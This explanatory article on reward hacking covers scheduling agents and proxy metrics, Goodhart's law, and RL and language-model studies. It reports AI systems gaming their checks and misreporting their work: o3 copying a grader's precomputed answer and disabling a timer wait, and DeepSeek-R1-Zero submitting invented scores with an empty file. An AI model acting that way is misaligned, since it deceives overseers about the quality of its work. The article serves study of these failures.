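# Reward hacking in multi-agent scheduling: when agents optimise a proxy metric that diverges from the system's goal

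## Scheduling, reward signals and proxy metrics

A scheduler is the part of a computing system that decides which work runs where and when. Engineers have traditionally written its rules by hand, such as "run the shortest job first". Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also trained schedulers by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its decisions by trial and error. The agent learns which decisions are good only from a number called the reward.

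Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises a proxy metric in a way that undermines, or fails to serve, the goal behind it. This can happen with a single learning scheduler. Sharing the scheduling among many agents adds another problem, because each agent has its own reward, which can rise while the system as a whole does worse.

### One small cluster

A cluster is a group of machines that work through a common stream of jobs. In *On the impact of MDP design for Reinforcement Learning agents*, Cunha and Chaimowicz (2021) give an example small enough to work out by hand, with a cluster of two processors. Three jobs arrive together, each needing a single processor, and they take two, three and four time steps to run. Only two jobs can start immediately, so one has to wait.

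Whether it is better to start the shorter or the longer jobs first depends on the metric. In the short-first order, the two-step and three-step jobs start immediately. The four-step job takes the first processor that becomes free and finishes at step six. In the long-first order, the three-step and four-step jobs start immediately. The two-step job starts when the three-step job ends and finishes at step five.

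| Measure | Meaning | Short-first | Long-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response time | Time from a job's arrival to its completion, averaged over jobs | 3.67 steps | 4 steps |
| Mean slowdown | Response time divided by the job's own running time, averaged over jobs | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| Makespan | Time at which the last job of the set finishes | 6 steps | 5 steps |
| Throughput | Jobs completed per time step | 0.5 | 0.6 |
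| Utilisation | Share of the available machine time in use until the last job ends | 75% | 90% |

The slowdowns come from Cunha and Chaimowicz, and the other rows are calculated from the same two schedules. Short-first does better on response time and slowdown but worse on every other measure. Slowdown is the least familiar of these measures, but the learning schedulers discussed below use it most. A job that never waits has a slowdown of 1. A three-step wait raises the slowdown of a hundred-step job only to 1.03, but it raises that of the two-step job to 2.5.

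The disagreement between the rows extends beyond these three jobs. TU Delft's *Measuring NFRs*, course material on distributed systems, describes a traditional trade-off between performance measures for individual jobs, such as waiting time, and those for the whole system, such as utilisation. Larger clusters add choices to the toy version. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Resource Multi-Machine Job Scheduling* (2017), for instance, jobs keep arriving, each needs both processor capacity and memory, and the scheduler has to choose which machine runs each job and when.

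### Learning from a reward

*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) presents DeepRM, an early scheduler based on reinforcement learning, which illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is what the agent observes, which in DeepRM is how much of the cluster is already booked over the coming steps and what the waiting jobs need. An *action* is either starting one of the waiting jobs or starting none and moving to the next time step. The agent receives a *reward* after each time step. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In DeepRM it is a small neural network that outputs a probability for each available action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, and designers often discount later rewards so that they count less.

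In each round of training, the agent schedules the same set of arriving jobs many times, twenty in DeepRM's case. For each time step, the training program compares the return that followed in each run with the average across the runs. It then adjusts the network so that actions with above-average returns become more likely and actions with below-average returns less likely. Most of the reported experiments repeat this for a thousand rounds. Training uses no feedback from users and no description of the cluster's purpose, so the reward is the only way to convey the designers' goals to the agent.

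At every time step, DeepRM's usual reward subtracts 1/T for each unfinished job, where T is the job's running time. In the small cluster, the penalty per step is 1/2 for the two-step job, 1/3 for the three-step job and 1/4 for the four-step job. Under short-first, these jobs stay in the system for two, three and six steps, so the return is −(1 + 1 + 1.5) = −3.5. Under long-first, they stay for five, three and four steps, so the return is −(2.5 + 1 + 1) = −4.5. Without discounting, the return is the negative of the summed slowdowns, so an agent that learns to raise its return also learns to lower mean slowdown.

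The system's managers usually supply the objective, and the agent learns a policy to match it, according to *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024). A different reward formula produces a different scheduler. Mao and colleagues note that a penalty of one per unfinished job per step targets mean response time, which they call completion time, while a flat penalty of one for each step on which any job remains unfinished targets makespan. They trained one version of DeepRM to minimise slowdown and another to minimise completion time. Neither malfunctioned, but each did worse than the other on the metric it was not trained for. The slowdown version had a mean slowdown of 2.81 and a mean completion time of 17.55 steps. The other version cut mean completion time to 15.08 steps, but its mean slowdown was 4.16, nearly 50% higher.

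The agent can also score well on its metric using a strategy that no designer specified. In a poster on DeepRM, Mao and colleagues traced its gains to holding big jobs back, even when there was room for them, so that small jobs could start promptly when they arrived. That policy is sensible if the goal is to reduce slowdown, but an operator who mainly wanted to keep expensive machines busy would consider it a fault.

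*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Resource Multi-Machine Job Scheduling* uses a reward with separate weights for jobs already scheduled, jobs in the queue and jobs in the backlog behind it. The return matches total slowdown when every weight equals one and there is no discounting. An engineer who changes a weight to make training smoother also changes the objective, perhaps without noticing.

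### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The goals for a cluster are something like finishing research, making users feel fairly treated, and spending money well. A training program can't measure any of these from the machines at each time step, but it can measure slowdown, so the designer rewards low slowdown and trusts that reducing it serves those goals. Slowdown is then a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal, as is nearly every reward in scheduling.

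Mao and colleagues count it as a strength of reinforcement learning that an agent can train for objectives too hard to model and optimise directly, provided that there are reward signals which "correlate with the objective". But a correlation describes how the system has behaved so far, and it may not hold once training changes that behaviour.

Economists met the problem first. Charles Goodhart describes how in a memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997). At the Bank of England around 1970, he helped estimate how much money people and firms would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relation looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending and steering by interest rates instead. Within a couple of years, the relation for broad money had broken down. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the switch to the new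 system, which had made banks compete for deposits in a new way. He also noticed that in most developed countries, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure of money the central bank had adopted as its indicator. He turned this into a joke in a footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia: if a government leans on a "previously observed statistical regularity for control purposes, that regularity will collapse". It became known as Goodhart's law, which people now usually cite in a broader form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

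The term "reward hacking", in its present sense, goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists it as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper describes it as a case where an objective has an easy solution that satisfies it literally but defeats the designer's intent, an idea that later work made mathematically precise. The running example is an imaginary cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut its eyes, and one rewarded for the amount of mess it cleans up can make more. The paper lists Goodhart's law as one of several sources of the problem. For example, the amount of bleach a robot uses may track how much cleaning it does, until the robot is rewarded for using bleach and pours it down the drain.

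Amodei and colleagues think that bad objectives have general causes, such as goals that an agent can observe only in part, which make the right objective hard for anyone to write down. They therefore disagree that a competent designer could solve the problem just by choosing better rewards. Their view seems correct for scheduling, because a careful designer can catch a badly chosen formula but still has no sensor for whether users are satisfied.

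### Why there are many agents

So far one agent has made every decision, but the number of possible decisions grows very fast with the number of jobs and machines. If ten jobs are waiting, a scheduler that may start any subset of them has 2^10 = 1,024 options at each step. If it must also choose among ten machines, each job has eleven options (one of the machines, or a further wait), which makes about 26 billion combinations before checking capacity. DeepRM avoids choosing among subsets by picking jobs one at a time while the clock is paused, so ten waiting jobs give it eleven options per pick.

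Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, gave two reasons for dividing control of a large system among many learning agents. The set of possible policies for the whole system is too big for a single learner to search, and there may be little or no central communication through which a single learner could control the system. The size argument is probably weaker now than in 1999, because neural networks let one agent handle far more states than a table could hold. The communication argument does not depend on the learning method, because a scheduler that must wait for information from every machine will often act late.

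When work is divided among agents, designers must choose what each agent optimises. The system objective, G, measures how well the whole system does what its designers intend. The agent reward, g, is the number that each agent trains to increase. Wolpert and Tumer called these "world utility" and "private utility", and their central question was how to derive private utilities from the world utility so that agents which succeed by their own measure also produce a good system. They point out that an engineer has more freedom here than a regulator facing human firms, since the agents have no prior interests to work around and the engineer writes every g from scratch. They argue that giving every agent G itself scales badly, because among many agents the effect of any one agent's action on G is lost in the noise from all the others.

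### Two gaps

A proxy can therefore diverge from its goal in two places: between G and what people want, and between an agent's g and G. Both gaps can occur in the small cluster.

G is mean slowdown with a minus sign, so higher is better. Short-first is then the best schedule, with G at −1.17. Suppose the four-step job is a storm forecast that has to be out by step five. Short-first delivers it at step six, one step late. Better training would not help, because the scheduler already maximises G, and G does not account for the deadline. G can also diverge from the system's goal when no job has a deadline. Goponenko, Lamar and colleagues, at the University of Central Florida and Sandia National Laboratories, report that popular scheduling metrics correlate poorly with overall aims such as fairness and the efficient packing of jobs onto machines. Their example is bounded slowdown, which puts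 a floor under very short running times so that tiny jobs do not dominate the average.

A gap between g and G can arise when the objective stays the same but control is split between agents. Suppose one agent places the four-step job and another places the two shorter ones, and each agent's reward g is minus the mean slowdown of its own jobs. Starting from the short-first order, the long-job agent can move its job ahead of the two-step job on the same processor. Its slowdown drops from 1.5 to 1, so its g rises. The two-step job now waits four steps and has a slowdown of 3, and G falls from −1.17 to −1.67. The other agent can limit the damage by moving the two-step job to the second processor, ahead of the three-step job, but G is then −1.22, still worse than at the start. Researchers call a reward *factored* if, whenever its agent alone changes its action, the reward rises exactly when G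 rises.

A milder form of the same gap appears with a single scheduler. In *Optimizing Redundancy Levels in Master-Worker Compute Clusters for Straggler Mitigation* (2019), the agent can start spare copies of a job's tasks so that one slow machine does not hold up the job. The reward for each decision is minus the slowdown of the job it schedules. Spare copies help that job, but they also occupy machines that later jobs need. The agent learns from sequences of consecutive jobs, so the delays to later jobs count in the return for the earlier decision. This remedy relies on one agent handling the whole sequence. If several agents divide the jobs and each learns only from its own, much of the delay counts in other agents' returns.

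The two gaps are independent and can cancel each other out. When the long-job agent jumped the queue, it lowered G but delivered the storm forecast on time, at step four. If a designer corrected that agent's reward to agree with G, the mean slowdown would improve again, but the forecast would be late.

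## Reinforcement learning systems that gamed their metric

The small cluster was hypothetical, but trained agents have also raised their reward at the expense of the goal it was meant to serve. In a few cases, researchers could measure both the reward and progress toward the goal. None of these agents schedules computing jobs, but the best-studied one controls traffic, which also involves deciding who moves and who waits.

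### The CoastRunners boat

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark of racing games and trained an agent on the score, assuming that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

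OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. The fault was obvious from watching the boat but would not have been visible from the scores alone.

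Google DeepMind (2020) treats the CoastRunners boat as a case of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a distant goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that each situation has a fixed value and the shaping reward is the value of the situation the agent enters minus the value of the one it leaves. Leaving discounting aside, these rewards add up to zero when an agent returns to where it started, whereas the targets in CoastRunners gave rewards on every lap. A scheduler with a small bonus for each job it starts would have the same loophole if it could stop and restart jobs.

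### Nine deliberately flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, systematically compared reward functions to study when gaming sets in, which one boat with one reward can't show. For each of four simulated tasks, they wrote a "true" reward representing what the designers want and one or more flawed proxies, with nine proxies in total. They trained agents on the proxies alone, then also scored them on the true reward.

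| Task | What the agent controls | True goal | One of the proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers | Short commutes and gentle acceleration | Mean speed in place of commute time |
| COVID response | Daily choice to tighten, relax or keep distancing rules | A balance of health, economic and political costs | The same balance without the political cost |
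| Blood glucose | Insulin dose every five minutes | Low expected cost of treatment | Low health risk |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | A plane flying over a river | Game score | Staying alive while shooting as little as possible |

Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability in four ways. They changed the number of neural network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task, and trained some agents for longer than others. In the traffic task, they rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. In the COVID task, they changed the amount of random testing, which gave the agent a better or worse picture of the epidemic.

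For five of the nine proxies, larger networks ended up with less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward held up across the smaller networks and then dropped sharply at a certain size, where the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions. They make systems harder to monitor because a trend line drawn through the smaller networks does not predict them.

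Increasing the other three kinds of capability also lowered the true reward, though less dramatically. Finer control of the cars lowered the true reward and barely changed the proxy reward. More testing in the COVID task had the same effect, but the true reward fell only slightly. Longer training in Riverraid, on a proxy that penalised jerky flying too little, raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true one. Larger networks had not gamed that proxy, so a proxy that is safe when one kind of capability increases may still be gamed when another does.

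Not every flaw did damage, either. In Riverraid, larger networks trained to survive without shooting flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points. But some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running, which counted as surviving for a long time without shooting.

Some of the failures also depend on whose goal counts as the true one. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than was saved on emergency visits. This is a failure for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but arguably a success for one who can afford to pay more for safety. The larger COVID agent imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored worse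 on the true reward only because that reward also counts the political damage from restricting people before they see signs of an outbreak.

### The car that would not merge

The traffic result is less open to that doubt. In this task, cars from an on-ramp join a busy highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which each car goes as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the car in front. The agent drives one or more of the merging cars and observes only those cars and their nearest neighbours. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high mean speed across all the cars.

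Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. Highway drivers no longer had to brake for merging traffic, and because they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, mean speed rose. Mean commute time also rose, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Pan and colleagues could see that both had risen because their simulator reported commute times as well as speeds.

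An example with invented figures shows how mean speed and mean commute time can rise together. Suppose nine cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each has three kilometres to go. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 25 metres per second and arrive in 120 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine travel at 30 metres per second and arrive in 100 seconds. Mean speed is then 27 metres per second, 8% higher than if it had merged. If the tenth car waits ten minutes and then drives at 30 metres per second, its commute takes 700 seconds, which raises the mean commute to 160 seconds, a third longer than if it had merged. Each extra second of waiting lengthens the mean commute but doesn't lower mean speed any further, because the stopped car's speed is already zero.

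Agents can game a proxy even when it correlates strongly with the goal. Pan and colleagues ran each agent thirty times at two points, very early in training and at its best proxy score, and correlated the proxy reward with the true reward across the runs. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive, even where gaming occurred. It was lower after training but still high. Mean speed in the merging task was the only proxy they found to be negatively correlated with its goal.

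This weakens the assurance that Mao and colleagues drew from reward signals that correlate with the objective. Correlation is still somewhat informative, since Pan and colleagues saw no gaming in the most strongly correlated pairs and the most gaming in the negatively correlated ones. But a clear positive correlation before training does not rule gaming out, for reasons that later formal work on hackable proxies made precise.

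The gap is also hard to notice without access to the true reward. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already checked. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

### Three kinds of misspecification

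Pan and colleagues sort their proxies into three kinds, which carry over easily to scheduling. The scheduling examples below are illustrations.

| Kind | What is wrong with the proxy | In traffic | In scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It contains the right quantities in the wrong balance | Acceleration, which stands for emissions, counts too little beside commute time | Electricity counts too little beside slowdown, so the agent keeps idle machines switched on |
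| Ontological | It uses a different quantity to capture the same concept | Mean speed replaces commute time as the measure of congestion | Jobs finished per hour replaces response time as the measure of prompt service, so long jobs wait |
| Scope | It measures only part of the system | The city monitors speed only on highways, and congestion moves to local streets | The operator measures delays in only one cluster, and the agent sends slow jobs to the next one |

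As networks grew, true reward fell for one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones and the only scope proxy. The sample is far too small and hand-picked to estimate rates, but the difference between types makes sense. A misweighted reward still penalises every harm the designers care about, though too lightly, whereas an ontological or scope error can leave some harm out of the reward entirely.

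Scope errors matter most when many agents share the scheduling. In the small cluster, the reward for the agent that placed the four-step job measured the right quantity, slowdown, but only for that agent's own job. Any reward that counts only an agent's own work has this flaw relative to the system objective. A designer who splits control among agents therefore introduces a scope error unless the rewards correct for it.

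### Language models and their test suites

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to write software, often rewarding them for passing automated tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for the goal of producing a working program.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) followed small open models through such training, scored them on a true reward as well, and reports that when cheating began, the true reward stopped rising in two of the models and fell in two others, much as it did in Pan and colleagues' simulations. Most other evidence comes from tests of finished models. They receive no reward for their test scores, so researchers treat cheating on a test as a sign of habits learned in training.

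METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, measured how often reward hacking occurred in runs of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports it in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad suite of software tasks, and in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The rate varied widely within RE-Bench. o3 cheated in 6 of 24 runs on a task about speeding up graphics-chip code, and in all 21 runs on a task about speeding up a training script.

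In one of the graphics-chip runs, the scoring program had already computed the correct answer to check o3's work. o3's code searched the running program for that answer and returned it instead of computing it. The code also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the result was correct and appeared to take almost no time.

METR found the RE-Bench cases by looking for implausibly high scores and then reading every run of the affected tasks, which also turned up many failed attempts to cheat. HCAST caps its scores, so cheating doesn't stand out. For those tasks, METR had another language model flag suspicious runs and then reviewed them by hand. When METR tried both methods on runs of a different model, each missed cases the other caught, so the true rates may be considerably higher.

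Unlike the boat, which had no concept of a race, o3 seems to have known that its shortcuts were not what the user wanted. After o3 had planned one of them, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the training-script task. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, found cheating in ten out of ten runs, and in three out of ten with an added instruction that described the situation more fully.

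It is unclear why models cheated so much more on RE-Bench than on HCAST. RE-Bench tasks let the model read the whole scoring function, but they may also be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave thirteen models the same multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or searching logs, in an environment that allowed both honest solutions and shortcuts. A grader outside the model's reach recomputed the answers, and a separate check of the run logs looked for exploits, so a run could be correct and still count as cheating. In one run, o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It found an index file left over from the grading system and copied the answers in two steps. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small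 model. It read the submission checker, which looked only for three numerical scores and the existence of a model file, and submitted plausible invented scores with an empty file.

The most quoted comparison is between two DeepSeek models. Thaman reports exploits in 0.6% of runs for DeepSeek-V3 (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero (10.0% to 18.5%). The 0.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the stated sample, so it is safer to read it only as meaning that exploits were rare. When the benchmark scores steps separately, each family of tasks has ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, but DeepSeek-V3's rates by family range from 0.4% to 0.8%.

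Newer tests give very different rates. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified 57.1% of the submissions as reward hacking, with shares from 16.3% to 82.5% depending on the kind of task. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% and Grok had a rate of 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The security company Gray Swan measured 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 in its own scenarios. Rates in those scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported. A cheating rate therefore depends on both the model and the test. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly presents its own counts as what its tool detected, not as an absolute claim about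 any model.

### Capability or training method

Pan and colleagues could vary network size while keeping the task and the reward fixed, but comparisons between language models usually change several things at once. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and their initial training on text, but developers then trained V3 mainly on worked examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. The gap between them could come from reinforcement learning, from R1-Zero's lack of worked examples, or from both, so Thaman calls the comparison observational.

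Ability seems to explain little of the spread in exploit rates across Thaman's models. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks with an exploit rate of 0%, while o3 completed 87.9% with an exploit rate of 11.8%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also saw no clear link between capability and cheating in cybersecurity tests of five newer models, which cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. The institute attributed much of the difference to training techniques.

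*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides better evidence on training. It compares four pairs of open models in which developers made the second model by training the first further, mainly with reinforcement learning. The second model gamed its instructions more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was 56% between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which is a different model from R1-Zero. Thaman's figures work out to a more than twentyfold increase. The models and tests differ, but the smaller increases here are a reason not to treat Thaman's ratio as the general effect of reinforcement learning.

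Even these pairs don't fully separate the effect of training from that of capability. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat, so part of the increase may reflect greater competence. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how long a model reasons before acting, without changing its training. All six models they tested gamed more at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, but the error bars overlapped for three. Two Claude models also gamed as much or more with no reasoning. If extra reasoning is a fair stand-in for capability, then capability has a small and uneven effect on gaming.

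Task difficulty matters more consistently. When Thaman made the honest route longer and left the shortcuts unchanged, exploit rates rose in all thirteen models, from 11.8% to 19.6% in o3 and from 0% to 1.2% in Claude Opus 4.5. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed every leaked answer from the test environment and found that nearly all the coding models tested still searched for one, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this behaviour to training environments that leaked answers, which is plausible, but the study observed only finished models.

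*EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less on a fixed set of programming problems. However, a stronger model can solve more of those problems without a shortcut, so it may still cheat as much on harder ones. For a scheduler, this would mean that good behaviour on a lightly loaded cluster is weak evidence of good behaviour on an overloaded one.

Cheating can also distort measurements of capability. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of the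 three a robust measurement.

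## Why strong optimisation separates a proxy from the goal

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, some proxies served their goals until the agents became more capable. Theoretical work explains why almost any proxy can fail this way, but it is much less informative about how much damage to expect.

### When a proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy as *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected return on the proxy and lowers the expected return on the true reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

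Take three scheduling policies for the same cluster, with invented figures. The proxy is utilisation, and the goal is to finish useful jobs.

| Policy | What the scheduler does | Utilisation | Useful jobs finished per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starts jobs cautiously and leaves gaps | 60% | 60 |
| B | Packs jobs closely together | 80% | 75 |
| C | Fills the machines with duplicate work | 99% | 40 |

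When the operator moves from A to B, utilisation rises and the system finishes 15 more jobs a day. Moving from B to C raises utilisation again, but the system finishes 35 fewer jobs a day. That move is a hack, and one such pair is enough to make utilisation hackable. An operator who had only run A and B would have seen the proxy and the goal improve together.

Hackability depends on which policies are available. If the cluster refused duplicate jobs, only A and B would remain, and utilisation would be unhackable.

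The effect of optimisation also depends on how much the proxy leaves out. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. In this example, a designer can safely omit rooms only if together they matter no more than any single room the proxy includes.

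### Why unhackable proxies are rare

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also requires the available policies to include an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. Under these conditions, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same return, or if they are equivalent, ranking all the policies in the same order. A useful proxy would therefore have to rank policies exactly as the true reward does.

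The set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions with some probability, meets the condition because it contains an open set. The set of policies within any fixed margin of the best return also contains one, as does the set of nearly deterministic policies. However, a neural network that shares parameters across many states can't adjust each probability separately, so the theorem does not strictly cover every neural scheduler.

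A policy's *visit count* for a state and an action is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is linear in these counts, because it is the sum of each count multiplied by the reward for that state and action. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, each reward function defines a slope with the same steepness and direction everywhere. Unless the slopes for the proxy and the goal point in exactly the same direction, some small change in the visit counts raises the proxy return and lowers the return on the goal. The agent can make that change when every small adjustment is available.

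A finite set of policies leaves out the policies in between, so a change that raises the proxy but harms the goal may not be available. Suppose the proxy for A, B and C is instead a penalty of one point for each day of duplicate work. A and B both score 0, and C scores −1. This proxy is unhackable on the three policies because, although it gives A and B the same score, it never scores a worse policy above a better one.

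The proxy becomes hackable once the scheduler can mix policies by choosing one at random each morning. If it chooses B with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1, it averages 71.5 useful jobs a day and a proxy score of −0.1. Switching to A every day raises the score to 0 but cuts the average to 60 useful jobs.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward, every finite set of policies with at least two different patterns of visits has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, and the proxy is the reward at the first tie. The result covers the set of all deterministic policies, but it is little help in practice because a designer would need to know how the true reward ranks them, and ten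 actions in each of a hundred states give 10^100 such policies.

The definition is deliberately strict. It counts a loss of one job in a million and pairs of policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem therefore shows that a safe ranking is hard to obtain, but not whether a particular training run will go wrong.

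### Why the true reward rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry, in which policies are points and rewards are slopes, to study the path that training takes. The possible visit counts form a solid shape with flat walls, and its corners are deterministic policies. Training on a proxy roughly follows the steepest route up the proxy's slope until it meets a wall, then continues along the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest.

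A simplified cluster has twenty machines but only enough useful work for six, and the scheduler can also run duplicates of that work. Each machine doing useful work is worth two points an hour, while each machine running duplicates costs one point an hour in electricity. The proxy is the number of busy machines.

| Stage of training | Machines on useful work | Machines on duplicates | Busy machines (proxy) | True value per hour |
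|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Useful work runs out | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Every machine is busy | 6 | 14 | 20 | −2 |

At first, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add useful and duplicate work equally, because each keeps a machine busy. The true value rises too, since useful work adds more value than duplicates remove. Once useful work reaches its limit, only more duplicates can raise the proxy, and each one lowers the true value.

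The angle between the two slopes determines how risky this is. At zero degrees, both rewards rank the policies in the same order. Below 90 degrees, training that starts inside the shape raises the true reward at first. This happens here, where the angle is about 72 degrees. Each wall can turn the path away from the true reward's slope, but a turn is less likely to make the true reward fall when the angle is small. The walls also bend the path further from the proxy's slope as training continues, so the true reward is more likely to fall the longer training runs.

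Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward rises and then falls as an agent optimises a proxy more strongly. They used small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and created proxies at different distances from the true reward by blending it with a second random reward. The true reward fell after a rise in 19.3% of experiments. Because the proxies were random blends, this figure is a poor guide to how often the pattern occurs with metrics that engineers choose.

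The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. The designer sets an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. In the twenty-machine cluster, θ is 72° and sin θ is about 0.95. The proxy gains at its maximum rate over the first stretch, but at only 0.71 times that rate along the wall, so training stops at the wall, where the true value is at its peak of 6.

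If θ is an upper limit, the true reward never falls during training. If the proxy's gain per unit of movement also only shrinks, the stopping point is the best one on the path for the least favourable true reward within that angle. Even with both guarantees, the result can still be far from the best possible. Six machines on useful work and none on duplicates would be worth 12 points an hour, twice the value at the stopping point.

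The rule eliminated the fall in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as any possible true reward within angle θ of the proxy might fall, even if the actual one would keep rising. Setting θ too low removes the protection. With an assumed angle of 40 degrees, the threshold in the example drops to 0.64, and training continues until the value is −2. A designer can estimate θ by occasionally measuring the true reward, perhaps with expert judgements, but would have to guess it for a scheduler whose real goal nobody can measure.

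### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The geometry assumes fixed rewards and a fixed environment. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) is broader and distinguishes four ways optimising a metric can break its relation to a goal. The scheduling cases below are illustrations.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from selecting for noise. Suppose an engineer tries a hundred schedulers in short simulations and keeps the one with the best score. The winner is probably good, but probably also lucky. If luck and true quality are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the winner's true advantage over the average is expected to be half its measured advantage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as the easiest to beat, since a statistician can discount the score for luck.

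Selection of this kind usually gives disappointing results rather than harmful ones, but this depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus an error. With bell-curve errors, the effect is weak. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the goal, the highest scores come mostly from the largest errors, and among those scores the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated.

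In the *extremal* variant, optimisation reaches conditions where the old relation no longer holds. In a standard model of a single machine with random arrivals and running times, mean response time is the mean running time divided by the fraction of time the machine is idle. Mean response time is therefore 2 mean running times at 50% utilisation and 3.3 at 70%. An operator who drew a straight line through those points would expect about 5 at 99%, but the model gives 100. The operator could not find the error by collecting more data from ordinary days without also knowing the shape of the curve.

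The *causal* variant arises when someone intervenes on a metric that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Utilisation and finished jobs normally rise together because both depend on how much work users submit. Policy C raises utilisation without any new demand, so no more jobs finish. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to changing students' grades without teaching them anything.

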